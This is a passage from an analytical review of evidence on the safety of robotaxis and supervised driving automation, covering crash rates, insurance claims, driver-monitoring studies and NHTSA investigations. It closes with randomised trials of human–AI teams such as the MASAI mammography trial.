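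In San Francisco, by contrast, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as IIHS's, and the correction for unreported injuries accounts for less than a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest probably comes from location. IIHS averaged over the whole urbanised area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is better in principle, but it makes the result depend heavily on a model. With IIHS's rate, corrected only for unreported injuries, Waymo's cars would have 64% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers, which is still a large reduction but smaller than the 90% that Waymo reports.

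Some questions that the IIHS data left open can now be answered with Waymo's longer record. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of cyclist crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but there were only three such crashes. The longer record has nine cyclist injury crashes, against an expected 65. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404.

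In these figures, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police files don't list untouched vehicles. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else, the crash does not count. The human benchmark also omits these crashes, but the comparison would make Waymo look safer than it is if robotaxis provoke more of them than human drivers do.

### Insurance claims

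Liability claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues compared the rate at which other people made claims for damage or injury against Waymo's cars with the rate for human drivers living in the same postal areas.

Their first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that their second study covered 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had nine property claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. Two injury claims is a small number, but about 25 would be expected if the human rate is right, and the 95% confidence interval still implies a reduction of at least 70%.

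Robotaxis are newer than most cars, so the second study also compared Waymo with only those human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this group. Newer equipment therefore explains little of its advantage.

Chen and Shladover (2024) point out in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that insurers only estimate how far their customers drive, which weakens the first study. The claims baseline also covers all roads, including freeways, while Waymo was driving on streets. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them probably makes the human drivers look too safe.

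Liability claims capture only part of the combined harm, because they normally concern crashes for which the insured driver may be to blame. Many crashes in which another driver ran into a Waymo would not appear. The claims results are best read as evidence that Waymo's cars seldom cause crashes, while the police and airbag data cover the crashes that claims miss.

### Human, pair and automation in one city

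Chen and Shladover's study is unusual because it compares a human alone, a human with automation and automation alone. All the driving took place in San Francisco, away from freeways. The people driving without automation worked for Uber. The supervised cars were prototypes from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox with a safety driver on board.

| Who was driving | Million miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
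|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human: Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Human and automation: test cars, 2019–2022 | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Automation: Waymo, 2022–2023 | 1.0 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Automation: Cruise, unpaid rides, 2022–2023 | 0.5 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Automation: Cruise, paid rides, 2022–2023 | 0.3 | 17 | 63.9 |

The companies testing automated cars had to report even minor damage, while Uber learned only of crashes that someone chose to mention, so the first two rows don't prove that adding automation made no difference. Two other studies recorded San Francisco ride-hail drivers with instruments in their cars and found 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles. Chen and Shladover suspect that the way the researchers combined those studies overcounted crashes, but the range shows how uncertain the human rate is. Cruise looks about four times as dangerous as a human driver if the human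 rate is 15.5, but only slightly worse if it is 50.5.

The supervised and driverless rows are easier to compare with each other because similar reporting rules applied to both. But the difference between them does not isolate the effect of removing the safety driver, since the supervised row mixes four companies' prototypes at different stages, and the driverless cars came later and drove more at night. With only 14 crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles. Cruise's much higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance, which is a good reason to assess each company's driverless cars separately.

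Injury crashes are less sensitive to reporting rules. The Uber drivers had about 3.7 per million miles and the supervised test cars 2.5, a third fewer. This is the closest the study comes to a result in favour of human plus automation, but the difference is of borderline statistical significance. Chen and Shladover also warn that the test-car reports may have left out injuries to people in other vehicles, and they draw no conclusion about which arrangement was safest.

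### A comparison that needs no mileage

Most robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* therefore uses quasi-induced exposure, the method that Leslie and colleagues used for Super Cruise, in which the count of one kind of crash substitutes for miles driven. The paper counts the times another vehicle ran into the back of a driverless car, and divides the number of times a driverless car hit a vehicle ahead by that count. The ratio measures how prone driverless cars are to hitting others.

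Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so for human drivers as a whole the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.121, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23, among crashes that caused a clear injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Other drivers rear-ended driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars rear-ended them. Excluding Waymo's cars, the ratio was 0.143, which suggests that other companies' cars also rarely hit the vehicle ahead, though the confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

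As with Super Cruise, abrupt braking could bias the ratio in the automation's favour by causing more rear impacts. This can be tested for Waymo because the IIHS study includes mileage. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead in two crashes and were struck in 13, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, they hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, a ratio of 0.09. Quasi-induced exposure therefore understated Waymo's advantage, because other drivers also ran into its cars 40% less often per mile than into human-driven ones. With so few crashes, the 40% figure could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a bias in Waymo's favour.

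Because the method does not use mileage, it cannot show how often a fleet crashes. A company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type would get the same ratio. The paper's other main findings have the same limitation. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, but a driverless fleet could still have many of them if its total number of crashes were large.

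The paper also documents three pitfalls in the federal data. Waymo lists no operator for its driverless cars, while Cruise listed a remote one, so a count of crashes with no operator includes almost only Waymo's. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because companies tow cars that cannot resume driving even when the damage is slight. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in injury severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars.

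### Deaths

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths, as the company acknowledges. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 22 per billion miles. At that rate, the expected number of fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles is about six.

If six is the right expectation, chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time and one or none about 2% of the time, so Waymo could show a lower rate only if it had at most one. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count, but *Data* describes one death in the federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the rider and drove off. The death belongs in the count even though few people would blame the robotaxi, because the human figure includes crashes like it.

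The estimate of six expected fatal crashes may also be too high, because Waymo's cars spend much of their time on slow streets. Scanlon and colleagues report that the national death rate is 0.94 per 100 million miles on local roads, compared with 1.60 on surface streets in general. Adjusting for that difference lowers the estimate to about 3.5 fatal crashes. Even an average fleet would then have one or none 13% of the time.

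The answer may change soon on city streets, since Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. It will take longer on freeways, where Scanlon and colleagues calculate that showing a 75% reduction in fatal crashes would take 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles, depending on the city, and showing a 25% reduction would take 8.4 to 21.4 billion.

A 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths is good reason to expect fewer deaths, but not to assume that deaths have fallen by 95%. The kinds of crashes that kill people differ from those that only damage cars. Pedestrian crashes make up at most 1% of police-recorded freeway crashes but 9% to 21% of fatal ones. A fleet could therefore do very well at avoiding ordinary collisions before anyone learned how it handles a person on the freeway at night.

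### Why this is not evidence for supervised automation

Waymo's record is not evidence that the driver assistance people can buy is safe. Its results do not necessarily apply to other robotaxis, as Cruise's crash rate shows, or to Waymo's own future service. Jang notes that each software release can change the risk abruptly, and that experience in San Francisco or Phoenix does not show how the same cars would perform in a city with different roads and pedestrians.

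A more basic difference is that supervised automation relies on a driver to catch its errors. In the simple model of errors and catches, its crashes depend on how many dangerous errors the automation makes and what share of them the driver misses. A driverless fleet has no one in the car to catch errors, so its crash rate reflects only the errors of that one system. The rate doesn't show what share a driver would miss when supervising a different system on a long commute. IIHS makes the same distinction in its statement on Waymo, warning that the monotony of supervising can reduce a driver's attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

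A driver supervising automation may be less safe than a robotaxi, despite the extra pair of eyes. Robotaxi software has to cope without a driver, but a company that keeps the driver can sell software that makes errors every few hundred miles. Its customers' safety then depends on whether they are watching.

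## How supervising drivers behave and how the pair fails

Crash rates do not show how often supervising drivers catch the system's mistakes, so researchers have put cameras in cars and analysed the data that cars transmit. Crash investigators have also studied cases where drivers failed. Findings from the field studies differ on how attentive drivers are, partly because the studies cover different moments.

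### A perfect score on Autopilot

The most favourable evidence is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 paper by Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They recorded Tesla drivers on camera and examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off or gave up control. These included 8,729 "tricky situations" that could in theory have led to a crash. Several people reviewed the recording of each one until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they found that the driver always had. *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of cases.

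That is a remarkable record, but it covers a short distance. Rei gives a total of 323,384 miles, of which drivers covered 34.8%, or about 113,000 miles, with Autopilot on. Manually driven Teslas have roughly one major collision every 2 million miles, so we would not expect any over that distance even if Autopilot made driving several times as dangerous. By the zero-event rule, a perfect score in 8,729 situations is also compatible with drivers missing one in 2,900. Tricky situations came up about every 13 miles, so drivers would miss one every 38,000 miles. If only one miss in 20 caused a major collision, these drivers would still have major collisions more than twice as often as people driving Teslas manually.

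The method could also miss some failures because it started from disengagements. If Autopilot drifted towards the next lane while the driver was reading a message, then corrected itself without a disengagement, the sample would not include the driver's lapse.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* criticises how MIT chose its drivers. Some were Tesla owners who volunteered after seeing flyers or posts on fan forums. Others borrowed MIT's cars after a check of their driving records, and received more training than an ordinary buyer. The Drive suspects that fans of the company would drive carefully for the cameras. One participant reported in a comment on Rei's post that they remembered the cameras only about 1% of the time, so how MIT recruited drivers may matter more than whether the cameras changed their behaviour.

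Rei summarises two explanations for the result: drivers learned where Autopilot was weak, and it made mistakes often enough to stop them trusting it too much. The participant who commented had learned, for example, that it handled the crests of hills badly. If that is why drivers were vigilant, better software could make them less vigilant, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

Interviews with 103 Tesla owners gave similar results. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that drivers found Autopilot relaxing and sometimes relied on it too much. With the test version of Full Self-Driving, drivers said they felt more stressed but better able to take over. These are self-reports, though, and people are poor judges of their own attention.

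### Taking over is routine

Pnina Gershon's group at MIT lent 14 drivers instrumented Cadillacs with Super Cruise for a month each. Control passed between the driver and the car about ten times per drive, according to *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (Dalgaard, 2021). Gershon had expected drivers to switch the system on when they joined a highway and leave it on until their exit.

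Dalgaard writes that people took over because they preferred to drive, not because of danger. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, a much larger study by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, suggests more practical reasons. They analysed data transmitted by 2,642 Cadillacs over 14 months, including 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on. In 57% of engagements, the driver steered against the system at least once, often to change lanes, which these models could not do by themselves. Drivers probably also took over because of exits and queues, which Yang and colleagues recorded after many takeovers.

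Drivers also chose easy conditions. The odds of using Super Cruise on a stretch of highway were about a quarter lower in heavy rain than in dry weather, and about 60% lower in fully congested traffic than in uncongested traffic. The median engagement lasted 2.6 minutes. People who think the car drives itself would not behave this way. Drivers probably contribute to safety partly by taking over before the system can fail.

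When Super Cruise unexpectedly reached a limit or had a fault, drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over the steering, compared with 1.7 seconds when they had started the handover themselves. A car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds.

### Hard braking under Super Cruise

LeBlanc and colleagues also compared how often cars braked harder than 2.6 metres per second squared. They matched each stretch of Super Cruise driving with other passes over the same piece of road within four hours of the same time of day, and adjusted for how freely traffic flowed. The odds of hard braking were 1.7 times as high without Super Cruise. This comparison is much better than Tesla's, which controls only for the class of road.

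The result may be due mainly to adaptive cruise control, the part of Super Cruise that keeps a set gap to the car ahead, with automatic steering adding little. In a separate analysis of similar Cadillacs, adaptive cruise control alone cut the odds of hard braking by 40% compared with manual driving. Super Cruise cut them by 42% compared with a mixture of manual driving and adaptive cruise control.

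A subtler problem is that pressing the brake switches Super Cruise off. The researchers compared stretches of continuous Super Cruise driving, so if a driver braked hard, the stretch would end just as the braking began. The Super Cruise stretches may therefore include only braking by the car, while the manual stretches include hard braking by drivers.

LeBlanc and colleagues looked separately at the five seconds after Super Cruise switched off. When the car had asked the driver to take over and no exit was near, hard braking was more common than in matched driving, even after they allowed for the general slowing that goes with a handover. The odds of hard rather than gentle braking were 2.2 times as high. The data did not show whether the driver or the car was braking. Either way, some of the hard braking that Super Cruise appears to prevent may instead happen in the seconds after it switches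 off.

None of the Cadillacs sent an automatic crash notification from a road where Super Cruise works. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because manually driven Teslas would have about a 70% chance of driving 1.7 million highway miles without a major collision.

### Getting used to it

Cameras can record what drivers do with their hands and eyes once they are used to the automation. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area one of two Volvo S90 sedans for four weeks each. They coded how often drivers on highways used a phone, ate, groomed themselves or handled other things. Volvo changed the software twice during the study, which split the volunteers into three groups.

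| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist on | Multitasking with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Multitasking with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Multitasking in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Multitasking in manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2.6 | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B | 3.0 | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C | 25.9 | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B at first multitasked less with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, but by the end they multitasked more. Group C multitasked about a third of the time throughout. This may be partly because the researchers stressed the system's limits when training the first two groups but its benefits when training group C. Group C also drove much more on highways and had newer software.

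The hours column is a reason to be careful with dramatic figures from this work. A correction to the account of group A in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) says that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. According to Reagan and colleagues' later analysis, they were 17 times as likely to do so as when driving manually in the same weeks, and about 10 times as likely as at the start. Both figures come from about an hour of Pilot Assist driving in the last two weeks, and drivers had their hands off the wheel for less than four minutes of that hour.

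NHTSA's larger *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* found no such problem. It lent ten vehicles to 120 drivers, also for four weeks each. The drivers covered 70,384 miles with both steering and speed automated, compared with roughly 2,000 miles of Pilot Assist in the IIHS data. They did other things at the wheel, but this was unrelated to whether they were using the automation. The two studies used different cars and measures, so the disagreement may be real.

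*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), the most informative study of habituation, measured how drivers responded to the car's own warnings. Fourteen people who had never used supervised automation were given a Tesla Model 3 for a month and drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot. When the steering wheel's sensor did not detect the driver's hands, the car showed a silent message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, then slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

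By the fourth week, silent warnings were 26% more frequent per mile than in the first, while warnings that escalated were 64% less frequent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before a warning escalated. Around silent warnings, they spent more time with their hands off the wheel, looking away from the road and doing other things. After a warning ended, they also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner.

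Autopilot shut drivers out 16 times, and 12 of those times it was the same driver. An average would describe that driver poorly. So would an average for the share of the automation's errors that drivers catch, since a few people may account for most of the missed errors. Mueller and colleagues did not study whole trips, so they cannot say how much of the time drivers were inattentive.

The steering sensor also measured attention poorly. In 52% of the silent-warning cases where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Drivers sometimes stopped a warning by nudging the wheel with a knee. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 11 of 14 systems poor at preventing this kind of misuse. Tesla's current system also uses a cabin camera, which is harder to circumvent but cannot detect what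 a driver is thinking about.

### Tesla's fatigue figures

Tesla, by contrast, argues from its own monitoring that Full Self-Driving makes driving less demanding, which leaves drivers more alert and better able to intervene. On North American highways in 2025, it recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million miles with the system on, and 2,744 in 2.05 million manual miles. The rates were 0.44 and 1.34 events per 1,000 miles, a rate ratio of 0.33.

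This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't control for the time of day, the length of the trip or who is driving. Selection could produce the whole difference if it were strong enough. Suppose the automation has no effect, and fatigue events are 11 times as common late in a long day. If such driving makes up 5% of engaged miles and 35% of manual ones, then:

[1 + 10 × 0.05] ÷ [1 + 10 × 0.35] = 1.5 ÷ 4.5 = 0.33

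However, studies of drivers' choices suggest the opposite pattern. LeBlanc and colleagues found that people were more likely to use Super Cruise at night and on quiet roads, where drowsiness should be worse. Some of the Tesla owners whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described driving tired with automation on. If Full Self-Driving users behave similarly, their choices about when to use it would make the system look worse than it is.

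Selection could still favour Tesla in other ways. A sleepy driver who ignores warnings may lose access to the system and have to drive the remaining miles manually. Tesla also used only about 0.13% of its engaged highway miles and 0.02% of its manual ones, without explaining how it chose them. The confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.36 is too narrow because it treats events as independent, when a few very tired drivers could each produce many of them.

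A more serious doubt concerns what counts as a fatigue event. Tesla says its monitoring system detects these events, and elsewhere says its drowsiness warning responds to "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include weaving in the lane, a tired driver is much less likely to show them while the car is steering, so the automation would reduce the number of detected events without making anyone less tired. Tesla could settle this by counting only signs in the driver's face, such as long blinks, and by comparing the same drivers at the same hour and the same point in a trip.

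Studies that measure the body directly give less reason to expect a threefold difference. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* recorded drivers' heart activity in a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo, and found no difference in arousal between manual and partially automated driving. But supervised sessions with researchers are unlike a long drive home, so this does not refute Tesla's result.

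A driver can also be wide awake and looking at a phone. Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million automated lane changes came within seven seconds after a warning about the driver's attention, and treats this as proof that drivers are highly attentive. But the drivers Mueller and colleagues studied learned to keep their lapses short enough to avoid the stronger warnings, so a low rate of warnings may partly reflect how well drivers know how long they can look away. Tesla also found that drivers in Europe looked at a mirror, side window or screen slightly more often before changing lanes when the system was on, but these were Tesla's own engineering drivers, whose job is to supervise the car.

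### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

Crash investigations start with cases in which the driver and the automation have already failed. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which the system was initially alleged to have been in use. It set aside about half because the data were inadequate, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant, which left 467 crashes.

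In 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. These crashes killed 14 people. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and 111 left it after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, apparently without realising it. In those 111 crashes neither the driver nor the car was steering, a failure that can happen only when the two share the task.

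Where it had enough evidence, NHTSA also estimated how long the hazard had been visible before impact. The driver could have seen it for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Most drivers in the crashes it analysed braked or steered only at the last moment or not at all. Ten seconds is several times as long as Super Cruise drivers typically took to respond to a takeover request, so slow reflexes cannot explain these crashes. The drivers were probably not looking, or saw the hazard and expected the car to deal with it.

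The investigation also found that Tesla's crash counts were incomplete. The company mostly learned of crashes from the cars themselves, usually when an airbag or similar restraint had deployed. NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, so Tesla could have missed four or five for every one it knew about. Even a severe crash could go unrecorded if the car had no mobile signal or the impact broke its antenna.

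This undermines any comparison of Tesla's telemetry with police records of other cars. It matters less when Tesla compares its own cars with the automation on and off, because the ratio of the two crash rates stays the same if both groups are missing the same proportion of crashes. Tesla's recent figures also include many crashes too mild to trigger an airbag. But nobody outside the company can check whether the missing proportions are equal.

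Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked in April 2024, after at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the update.

Two investigations of Full Self-Driving were also open as 2026 began. One began in October 2024 with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The other began a year later with 58 reports, 14 of which involved crashes, of traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The time available to the driver matters more in red-light cases than in most, because the driver has very little warning when a car stops properly and then sets off again while the light is still red.

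### A crash in Mountain View

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates fewer crashes than NHTSA but in more depth. It investigated the crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, as he drove to work in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. His Tesla Model X was in the carpool lane of US Highway 101 with Autopilot on. According to The Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot danger from “passive vigilance” effect* (2020), a separate exit for Highway 85 leaves from the left there. Between the exit and the carpool lane is a widening triangle of road with painted edges, which ends at a concrete barrier.

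Eight seconds before the crash, the car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph. It then began steering left, into the triangle. Four seconds before impact, it was no longer following anything, so the cruise control began to accelerate the car towards the 75 mph Huang had set. The car hit the barrier at 71 mph. Neither Huang nor the car had braked or steered away, and no collision warning had sounded.

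The car did not detect Huang's hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash, and phone records showed a game had been active during the drive. Autopilot had alerted him to hold the wheel earlier in the trip, but not in the final 15 minutes. The NTSB blamed Autopilot's limits, Huang's distraction and overreliance on the system, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers.

Huang had told his family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards the barrier at this spot, and he had corrected it on earlier trips. In the error-and-catch model, he missed an error he had caught before. Knowing a system's weak points may explain the perfect score in Fridman and colleagues' study, but it evidently does not guarantee that a driver will be watching when the car reaches one.

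A steel cushion in front of the barrier should have absorbed much of the impact, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the driver would probably have survived if the cushion had been intact. A table of crash rates would count this as one major collision and leave out the cushion's role.

The same monitoring failure occurred in another crash. Fortune (2019) describes the NTSB's findings about a Tesla on Autopilot whose sensors detected the driver's hands for only 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds. The car gave four visual warnings and one audible warning, but Autopilot stayed on, and the driver's hands were undetected for the final 3 minutes and 41 seconds.

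Cases like these can identify a fault that needs fixing, and they sometimes reveal crashes that a company's data missed. But they cannot give a crash rate, because investigators do not know how many times other drivers passed the same barrier safely with Autopilot on. They also leave out the crashes that the automation prevented, and they cannot show what share of errors drivers catch. The catch rate is zero in NHTSA's group of 211 crashes, because each is one that the driver failed to prevent, and it was 100% in Fridman and colleagues' tricky situations. Both figures result largely from how the researchers found their cases.

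### A catch rate that changes with experience

The drivers Mueller and colleagues studied replaced long lapses of attention with short, frequent ones. Whether that makes them safer depends on how long before impact a hazard appears. If a driver needs three seconds to react after looking up, a lapse is dangerous only when it leaves less than three seconds before impact. The table shows the chance of missing a hazard that appears at a random moment.

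| How long the hazard is visible | Ten 4-second lapses an hour | One 30-second lapse an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 seconds | 0% | 0.7% |
| 3 seconds | 1.1% | 0.8% |

With eight seconds of warning, a driver can safely look away for five. The short lapses are therefore harmless, while the long one is dangerous for 25 of its 30 seconds. With only three seconds of warning, any lapse is dangerous, and the short ones are worse because they add up to 40 seconds an hour, more than the long one's 30. The same month of experience could therefore make drivers better at catching a slow drift towards a barrier and worse at catching a sudden swerve.

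Experience also changes what drivers expect. An owner who has seen the car fail at a particular junction may watch more closely there and less closely everywhere else. A software update can remove that fault and introduce one that drivers have not learned to expect. A catch rate measured in someone's first month is therefore a poor guide to the same person's driving a year later. None of these field studies followed new users for more than about a month.

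The Drive reports that Elon Musk has said serious Autopilot crashes almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. That could be true even if experienced users were safer, because they probably account for most of the miles. Tesla already collects the data needed to find out whether experienced users are safer, but it would have to break down its collisions and mileage by how long each owner had been using the system.

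## Randomised trials of people with and without automation

A company that can switch a feature on remotely could choose at random which cars get it. With enough cars, the two groups will be nearly alike in how carefully people drive, how close they live to a highway, how often they stay at home in the rain, and other respects that nobody has thought to record. The confidence interval allows for any remaining imbalance due to chance.

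Randomised trials are routine in medicine, but *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*, a review of in-car technology, describes them as rare in traffic safety. There appears to be no published randomised trial of supervised automation with crashes as the outcome.

### Comparing people by assignment

Some drivers who get a feature will leave it off, and a few will watch films while it steers. Comparing those who used it with those who didn't reintroduces selection bias, because drivers choose which group they are in. Suppose 100,000 randomly chosen cars get a feature that has no effect on safety. Half belong to careful owners, who have 200 crashes a year between them, and half to careless owners, who have 400. If only the careful owners switch the feature on, its users will have half as many crashes as the non-users. Comparing all 100,000 cars with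 another 100,000 randomly chosen cars that did not get the feature correctly shows no effect, because each group has 600 crashes.

Statisticians call this analysis by assignment, or "intention to treat". It suits the question of how safe a driver and automation are together because it counts everything that follows from putting the feature in the car, including automation errors that drivers miss, misuse, owners who never use the feature and any loss of manual driving skill. If the analyst counts crashes per car instead of per mile, it also includes any extra driving that the feature encourages. The drawback is that it measures the effect of having the feature, which may be smaller than the benefit or harm to someone who uses it on every trip.

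In the early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, which had performed very well on test tracks. Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups had similar crash rates overall but different types of crashes. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented, so the brakes may still have reduced harm. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, which reports the trial, identifies six ways drivers compensated for the better brakes. One was that they felt safer and paid less attention, which track tests would not have revealed.

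### Reading mammograms with and without AI

The best example of a randomised trial of humans with AI is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a breast screening trial in southwest Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, and either can recall the woman for further tests or refer a difficult case to a joint meeting.

In the trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), 106,106 women came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022, and 172 declined to take part. After the images were taken, a computer randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to a procedure that used Transpara, a commercial AI system.

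Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks around suspicious areas, but they were instructed to finish their own reading first.

The radiologists made every final decision and often disagreed with the software. They were told to recall women in the very highest risk group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Transpara failed to analyse 342 examinations in the AI group, so these received ordinary double reading. Hernström and colleagues still counted them in the AI group, which is right for a health service deciding whether to buy the software, because the service would have such failures too.

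The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

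| | With AI | Double reading without AI | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers in 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. There were also 12% fewer interval cancers, but this result is less certain because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show "non-inferiority", here meaning that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. A 20% margin may be reasonable for software that nearly halves the work of scarce specialists, but it would be much harder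 to defend for a convenience feature in a car.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the other 65 would probably have been found later or never without AI. Finding such tumours early can save lives if they are dangerous, but leads to needless treatment if they are harmless. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that often needs no treatment.

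Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, but this improvement needs the same caution. Sensitivity would have reached 78.4% even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), because the extra detections count as successes. Detection, like hard braking in cars, responds quickly to a new system but doesn't directly measure the harm that matters.

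In MASAI, one radiologist with AI read most scans in one group, and two radiologists without AI read the scans in the other. No group had a single radiologist without AI, or AI alone. Because the trial compared complete procedures, it cannot show how much of the gain came from the risk scores, the marks or the choice of which scans got a second reader.

The same sixteen radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read for, so the trial rules out the possibility that better radiologists worked with the AI. But they knew which procedure they were using, which could have affected how carefully they looked.

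How humans and AI divide the work may matter a great deal. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI in other ways raised detection by only 4–5% over double reading. They suggest that different software or a different procedure could explain the smaller increases.

Experience with the system may matter too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves about 94 cancers with AI and 58 without among the remaining women, so the advantage with AI rose from roughly 20% to roughly 60%. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to use the system and to trust it more. The numbers are small enough that the change could be due to chance.

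### Better than the human, worse than the better of the two

MASAI had no group with AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. Many laboratory experiments do include such a group. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each difference in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

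People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Both results can be true because the second baseline is higher whenever the AI alone is more accurate than people alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%, which was 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI alone. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

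Across the experiments, humans working with AI did better than either alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

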